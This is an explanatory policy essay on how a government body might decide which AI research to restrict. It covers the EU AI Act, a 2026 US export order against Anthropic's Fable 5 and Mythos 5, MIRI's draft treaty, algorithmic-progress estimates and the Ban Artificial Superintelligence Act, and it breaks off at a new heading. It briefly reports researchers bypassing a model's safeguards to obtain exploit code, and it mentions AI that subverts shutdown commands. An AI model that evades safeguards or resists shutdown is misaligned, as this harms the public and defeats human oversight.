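# How to design a government body that decides which AI research is restricted

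## What restricting AI research means and who can do it now

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of finding methods for building and training AI systems and studying how they behave. It is ordinarily open to anyone with the skill and the computers. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would restrict some of this research because certain results could help someone build a dangerous system. These proposals include several bills and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. Any such scheme needs a public authority to decide which research is restricted. Here, *deciding body* means that authority, whether it is a commission, a government department, a unit inside one, or a division of an international organization.

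Governments have restricted research in other sciences. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. British law has made it a crime since 1990 to experiment on human embryos without a license.

*Restricted research* means all research under the body's rules. It is either *controlled research*, which may go ahead under monitoring or with approval, or *prohibited research*, which nobody may do. For example, a body might let a university study a new way of training models on condition that it reports its results, but forbid any attempt to build a system that redesigns itself without human involvement.

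### Four things a state can restrict

Suppose a team at a company thinks of a training method that would give the same performance with a tenth of the computation. The team is doing research when it tests the idea on small models, and publishing research when it posts a paper describing the method. The company may then spend months using the method to train a large model in a data center, and later release it to paying customers.

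A state can intervene at any of these points, and what it stops depends on which one it chooses. If it bans release, the company keeps its model and others can still read the paper. If it bans training large models, anyone outside the ban's reach can still use the method. Rules on research or publication apply to the method itself, but they also affect many more people, including students and academics who will never train a large model.

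A body that decides which AI research is restricted deals with conducting research and publishing it. It also deals with training where the law requires developers to get approval before developing more capable systems, because whoever approves the project has to judge its research plan. Release is mainly a matter for product regulators, though most of the powers governments hold today apply to release.

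### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress in AI draws on three inputs. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Data* is the material the model learns from, such as text, images and computer code. *Algorithms* are the model's internal design and the procedure for training it.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

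*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability, so a developer gets more for that outlay. With the tenfold saving in the example above, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that used to take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Work on such methods is part of *capability research*, which aims to make general-purpose AI systems more able or cheaper to train. Algorithmic work is much harder to oversee than compute, because an inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, while a new algorithm may fit on a few pages or in one employee's memory.

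### The European Commission's powers stop short of research

The two public authorities with binding powers described here are the European Commission, which regulates models on the European market, and the US Department of Commerce, which regulates exports. Neither has a statutory power over AI research itself, so they would need new legislation to decide which research is restricted. The Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force that dates from October 2026, has no known power to give orders to anyone outside government. Some other country's law may contain a power over research.

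The Commission gets its powers from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model above would fall below that threshold, with or without the better algorithm.

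Article 2 of the Act exempts research in two ways. The first exemption covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Both apply regardless of how dangerous the work is, and the second is as useful to a company as to a university. A company can invent a more efficient training method, publish it and try it on an unreleased model without needing the Commission's permission under the Act.

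One duty does apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen during training. This notice doesn't give the Commission the power to veto the training run.

### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American case is messier because the government used a general trade power on a problem it had just chosen to handle by voluntary means. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

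A week later, on 9 June, the AI company Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disclosed this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a records request by the watchdog group Protect Democracy. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

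The government's reasons came out slowly and in part. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Neither his account nor Anthropic's sets out that evaluation, and neither can substitute for it.

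The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter from Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule, according to Lawfare. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, and that no interagency review took place in this case.

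The legal basis for such an order is doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence use by parties from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

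Even if the models count as controlled technology, Commerce still has to show that answering a user's prompt exports them. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, not the source code or the model's weights (its trained parameters). BIS has previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce will probably reply that a rival can collect answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak because the rules already exclude compiled software from the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June.

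The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. S&P Global described the order as only "partially" reversed. The formal controls were gone, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on who else could have Mythos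 5.

In the same weeks, OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to, with no reported order. Both companies then pressed for a codified review process to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic has said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Kessler was less keen on new rules. He expected the government to write more of them for frontier models, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more security. He also said that companies which stay out of the voluntary scheme now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal".

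All of this concerned release, and the order came closest to restricting research when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models. Giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology, as Harvard Law Review accepts, so export law can affect who in a laboratory may work on a model. On similar reasoning, Commerce might try to require a license before an American researcher shares an unpublished training method with a foreign colleague. But the two provisions it cited would not let it stop a team of US citizens from running the same experiment among themselves.

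### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government's next steps were voluntary or advisory. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

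Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The change can mislead readers, because the research literature and several legal drafts use a similar term, *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), for AI far more able than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though drafters define it in different ways. In US executive documents, "Super Intelligence" now covers AI of any kind.

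Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Most public information about its work comes from a charter obtained by *The Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* and described in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The Force is to study AI risks to sectors such as energy, finance and water, and recommend changes to the law. It may consider legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and about cases where someone bypasses a model's safeguards. Its report is due within 120 days, or by the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

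These are the tasks of an advisory group. The published accounts of the charter identify no statute behind the Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization. Its members do hold powers of their own. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, runs the Federal Trade Commission, but his authority there gives the Force none.

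The Department of Justice then announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It focuses on misuse, including by foreign states and criminal organizations. It will also advise on legislation, so it could in principle propose a power over research, though its founding memorandum calls for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

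## Deciding whether research itself needs restricting

A government that wanted to hold back dangerous AI could limit large training runs, which are easier to oversee, and leave research alone. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues in detail that this would fail. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to postpone it, perhaps for decades, because they doubt that developers will learn to control it in time. Their reasoning about computation applies to any capability a government wants to keep out of reach, so readers who don't share that doubt can still assess whether the reasoning is sound.

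The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea".

Their first reason is steady algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to catch it. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous.

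The second reason is that progress sometimes jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. With steady progress, regulators would see their limits becoming less effective, but a jump might give them no warning.

Finally, an approach other than deep learning (training large neural networks on data) might work with far less computation. Scher and colleagues name no candidate and give no estimate, so this possibility is hard to weigh. Legislators would also find it hard to restrict a method nobody has thought of.

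### How long the limits would last

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a gap of size *G* closes in

t = ln G / ln r years.

The draft's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, t is 4.61 / 1.10, so after about 4.2 years someone could match the smallest run banned today without telling anyone. This takes about 2.6 years if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, and about 1.1 years if it improves 60-fold. A sudden 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed would narrow the gap to a factor of about 14, which further 3-fold yearly improvements would close in 2.4 years.

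Matching a 10²⁴ FLOP run falls far short of building ASI. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The approved runs are probably the greater worry, because after the same 4.2 years a run just under the ban would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run today. To prevent this, the draft would have inspectors check that approved runs use only known methods, for example from a whitelist, a rule that already restricts what developers can do with research.

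The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- Progress continues at the same rate after large training runs stop.
- A new method saves as much computation in a small run as in a large one.
- The method reaches people outside the laboratory that found it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that secret algorithms and proprietary data could slow developers with little computation, though they would still catch up in the long run if some progress were shared.
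- The thresholds stay where they are, although the draft lets the parties change them.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers' estimates of *r* differ by more than a factor of ten. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of the tasks models can complete. Its figure includes post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason.

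In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto one capability scale. They then measured how capability rises with computation within three families of Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is 6, but it depends heavily on which family they use.

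The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of benchmark performance, it measures how quickly the smallest training run to reach that level has shrunk. The median across levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is about 60, pulled up by one level with an apparent rate of 30,000. A commenter on the full post argued that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. The post's overall estimate is 20 times a year.

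Still, catch-up is the right thing to measure here, because a hidden developer only has to repeat what a larger one has done. Part of that catch-up comes from distilling larger models. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models and so could keep distilling them, but there would be no new, larger models to distill.

The lowest estimate, a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment that trained small models with each year's published recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold saving and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. If the same split holds for large models, a body that restricted only work on algorithms would miss most of the progress. It may not hold, since large models have the capacity for lower-quality data and may gain less from careful filtering.

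*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor (range) | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small pretraining runs | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 10.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 (1.5 to 64, as later updated) | 4.2 |
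| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Task length, with post-training | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, with post-training | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The last column shows the result of the formula above for each central figure. The ranges are not all the same statistical kind, but most are wide enough to change the policy. At a factor of 2 a year, the draft's limits would last more than six years, and at a factor of 50, little more than one year.

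### Why a limit on computation may slow research too

Most of these estimates assume that a better method is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

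They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the computation typical of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the switch to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year, which would close the hundredfold gap in 6.2 years. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20.

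This weakens the case for restricting research. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4 times a year, so part of the measured "algorithmic" progress came from using the same few inventions in larger and larger training runs. A cap on computation would end that part. It would also make new inventions harder to recognize, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports similar evidence from a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. Limits on computation might therefore achieve some of what a research restriction would, without anyone having to read research plans.

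But there are good reasons not to rely on this. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, an objection raised in Epoch AI's review. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found almost no sign of such scale effects in its own data. Its estimate for the transformer is also reported inconsistently. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a 60-fold saving, while Scher and colleagues take a figure of 7.2 from it. A 60-fold jump would use up nearly all of the draft's hundredfold margin.

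A good deal of research also fits under the draft's limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than 8 H100 equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100 equivalents is half the draft's limit on unmonitored chips, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its threshold for monitoring. Researchers under a cap would also have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

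Automated research could make all of these rates too low. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that AI progress would speed itself up, with no added staff or chips, if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9 percent and rising. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such a loop is possible, limits on hardware would not prevent very rapid progress. In its review, Epoch AI considers such an explosion less likely than not, because it expects computing shortages to slow progress. A government that relies on chip limits alone is assuming that Epoch AI is right.

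### What the other controls can do

The simplest alternative to restricting research is to lower the chip limits as methods improve. Suppose a government starts with the draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips and cuts it to a third each year. The allowance reaches a single chip after about two and a half years, and after that the government is monitoring individual machines. If small-scale progress is only 1.5 times a year and the cuts match it, reaching a single chip takes almost seven years. So a country that believes the low estimates could tighten its chip rules for years before it had to restrict research. Scher disagrees and thinks neither chip controls nor research restrictions would be enough alone.

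Controls on release, such as the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, apply to a model that already exists. They are well suited to preventing harms that customers cause, and they don't restrict research, but they do little about a model that its developer uses privately or a thief steals. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which is more invasive. A model that can do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms without being released.

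Societies handle most dangerous technology by building defenses against it. If a capability first appears in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, defenders have roughly four years at the 3-fold rate before an unmonitored run can reproduce it, and two years at the 10-fold rate. That might be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, are much cheaper to mount than to stop, and that ASI could lead to kinds of weapon nobody has prepared for. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology would be catastrophic. They give no estimate to support this judgment, which is more persuasive about ASI than about the next generation of models. For a specific danger, a government can ask the people responsible for vaccines or network security how long they need.

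### What a restriction would gain and cost

Scher guesses informally that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, 10 percent of the effort would turn a 3-fold yearly gain into about 1.12-fold, and the hundredfold gap would take 42 years to close instead of four. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and AI systems might replace some of those who stop.

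Most obviously, restricting research means losing the benefits that better general-purpose AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using existing models and that the draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. These make up for only part of the loss, because a narrow system can't replace every use of a more capable general one, and Scher and colleagues admit that the restriction might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

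Restrictions could also hinder safety research. Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles, came out of work on making models less harmful, but Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make models more capable. A rule against improving general-purpose models could easily cover it. Restricting such work would be self-defeating under the draft, because one condition it suggests for lifting the restrictions is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has had years of demonstrated success.

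Some developers hope to use advanced AI to do that research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. This is a reason for caution about relying on automated researchers, but it doesn't show that human researchers would make enough progress by studying only today's models.

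A country that restricts research may also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose a global agreement, which they say has no political support yet. Until one exists, a national body would place the whole burden on its own researchers and gain only a short delay. It might do better to stop valuable methods from leaking abroad, but that would protect the country's lead without halting any research.

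There are also objections from freedom of inquiry and from the risk of authoritarian abuse, which apply even where a restriction works.

### When a research restriction adds something

A legislature could use the following conditions as a checklist. The case for restricting research is strong only if all of them hold.

- The harm can come from a model that its developer never releases, or that someone beyond the regulator's reach can train. If it comes only from customers' misuse, controls on release are enough.
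- The computation needed for the dangerous capability is falling quickly in small runs as well as in the largest ones.
- Tighter chip limits would soon extend to equipment that the state cannot monitor, or should not.
- Researchers can develop and test the methods in question on hardware below those limits. If they need a large cluster, the chip rules already reach them.
- Defenders need more time than the remaining gap in computation gives them.
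- The methods are not yet widely known, and other countries able to find them would accept similar rules or need years to catch up.
- Officials can tell the research apart from safety work and ordinary applications well enough that the restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

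## Defining the restricted research and keeping the definition current

A researcher has to know before starting a project whether the rules restrict it, so the body needs a definition that people outside it can apply. Regulators in other fields have defined restricted work in four ways: by listing topics or materials, by setting a numerical limit, by judging what the work is likely to produce, and by judging its purpose. US policy on biology research began with lists and has moved to judging likely results, and it has had problems with both.

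### Lists of topics

In 2012, during a dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government began overseeing federally funded "dual-use research of concern". Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also cause serious harm. The policy covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and researchers could expect it to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to transmit.

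A biologist could check the policy's list of agents in a minute. But the list included no coronaviruses, even though one had caused the SARS epidemic nine years earlier, so the policy didn't cover an experiment to make a coronavirus more transmissible.

A list of techniques can also cover too much. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had safety guidelines for experiments that recombine DNA. They apply to a lot of routine genetic engineering but leave out work on dangerous unmodified microbes. In August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards that would also remove "red tape for low-risk research". It would cover unmodified agents that cause disease in humans, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026).

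An AI law could go out of date in the same way. If it restricted research on transformers, developers could switch to another design. Scher and colleagues warn that even a ban on all machine learning might encourage researchers to look for approaches outside the legal definition. A list of permitted methods, such as the draft treaty's whitelist for approved training runs, blocks dangerous new methods, but harmless new ones also have to wait until an official adds them.

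### Numerical thresholds

A numerical limit leaves less room for argument. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their own FLOP limits still need a good deal of explanation. Their draft agreement counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher, so developers gain nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic. It also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

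FLOP limits also cover large but harmless runs, such as those for weather models. The draft therefore lets officials exempt safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities they consider safe.

A research idea can't be measured in FLOP, so the body could instead restrict any method that at least halves the computation needed for a given result. But this would miss gradual progress. Ten papers that each save 10 percent would together cut the computation to about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). That is a year of progress at the rate of 3-fold per year, but none of the papers would come near the limit. Whether a method reached the limit would also depend on the size of the test, because some methods save much more in large runs than in small ones.

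### Expected results

The current US biology policy no longer depends on a list of agents. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives an organism new or stronger properties that make it more dangerous. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

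- It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one.
- It could have significant negative consequences for society, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

Work that "could potentially" produce such an outcome is in a separate category, and can receive funding if an independent review body finds that it does not meet the stricter definition. The policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage, so one reviewer could set the threshold at 1 percent and another at 20 percent.

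This kind of definition goes out of date slowly. The seven outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2012 policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson traces most of them to the Fink Report, a 2004 expert study of dangerous biology. He welcomes the separate treatment of uncertain cases because no lists can cover everything biologists might do.

But a definition based on outcomes catches a lot of ordinary science. US agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The bacterium was not on the 2012 list of pathogens. Biologists often study an antibiotic by finding which mutations make bacteria resistant to it, and conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes in the definition.

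The wording also creates work for people whose research clearly falls outside the restrictions. Institutions have to check all their life sciences research against the definitions, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. ASPR, the government's preparedness office, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, expects that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

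The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Instead, an interagency group will monitor how AI and biology are being combined, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. Exempting computational work makes some sense in biology because somebody has to make the organism before it can infect anyone. In AI, the nearest equivalent to making the organism is a large training run. A body that waited for a large training run before acting would be regulating training again, and it would have no control over methods that work on a few chips.

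### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Its *general-purpose criterion* treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A water-treatment plant may therefore keep chlorine, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The convention also lists certain chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, but its prohibition covers unlisted toxic chemicals too.

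This definition has lasted well. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals. Member states added them only in 2019, but the attack still broke the convention because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose.

A researcher's purpose is a poor guide to which AI research should be restricted. Someone who improves a general-purpose model can honestly say that the work is for medicine and education, but the model also gets better at other tasks. A test based on purpose misses well-meaning researchers who discover something dangerous, and it may catch harmless work by people whose motives officials distrust.

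The condition about type and quantity is more useful because a deciding body could use it to check whether a project's design fits its stated aim. For example, a hospital team that wants to detect tumors has no obvious reason to test its model on computer programming.

### The four categories in Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI draft combines several of these approaches. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, meaning the methods by which each country checks that the others are complying. Scher and colleagues then name four categories:

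- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed
- methods of spreading training across many places that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the FLOP limits
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

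The draft covers chip research because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. It also covers all approaches to AI, so a company could not avoid the restrictions by abandoning neural networks.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds. If officials apply them only to single large advances, the ten small papers in the earlier example are all legal. If they apply them to any contribution to a large advance, most machine learning research is restricted.

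The commentary on the article says the prohibition has to cover algorithms for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions, but the article's first category covers only training methods. A technique that made an existing model far more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer might therefore be allowed.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Applying the exemption therefore requires the same judgment as applying the restriction, which is whether the results advance those capabilities. A research team doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it works in a hospital.

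Under the draft, an international Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to make controlled research available to the division. The ban on prohibited research would also cover funding, teaching or publishing it. The draft gives no criteria for deciding which category research belongs in. One possible criterion, used in US biology policy, is the likelihood of a dangerous result. An AI body could prohibit projects with a substantial chance of a large capability gain and control those where the chance is small but real.

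### The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead defines a forbidden system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, and it has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban.

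The bill's sponsors, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar, changed their description of the banned systems within three weeks. Early in September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An announcement from Sanders's office in the same period, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used the phrase "surpass human intelligence" and extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

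The sponsors' press release introducing the bill described the forbidden system as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* contains the text, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the system similarly.

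These differences affect which systems are banned. Suppose an AI is as good as people at accounting, translation and programming but poor at planning and original science. The early summary arguably bans it, and might well have banned products already on sale. The later wording does not, because the AI equals people in some fields and surpasses them in none. Scher and colleagues define ASI more narrowly still, as AI that is smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Their definition can be this narrow because Article VIII restricts research that leads toward ASI long before anyone reaches it.

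Any ban on a level of capability is hard to apply before a system is trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. Under the Act, a company might find out that it had built an illegal system only by testing it. The sponsors foresee this to some extent. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

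For researchers, the Act's temporary pause on "advanced AI development" probably matters more than the ban. The pause would last until the department had rules and a review process. Neither the summary nor the press release defines "advanced". Casar also said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", which comes closer to a restriction on research.

### Three projects under both definitions

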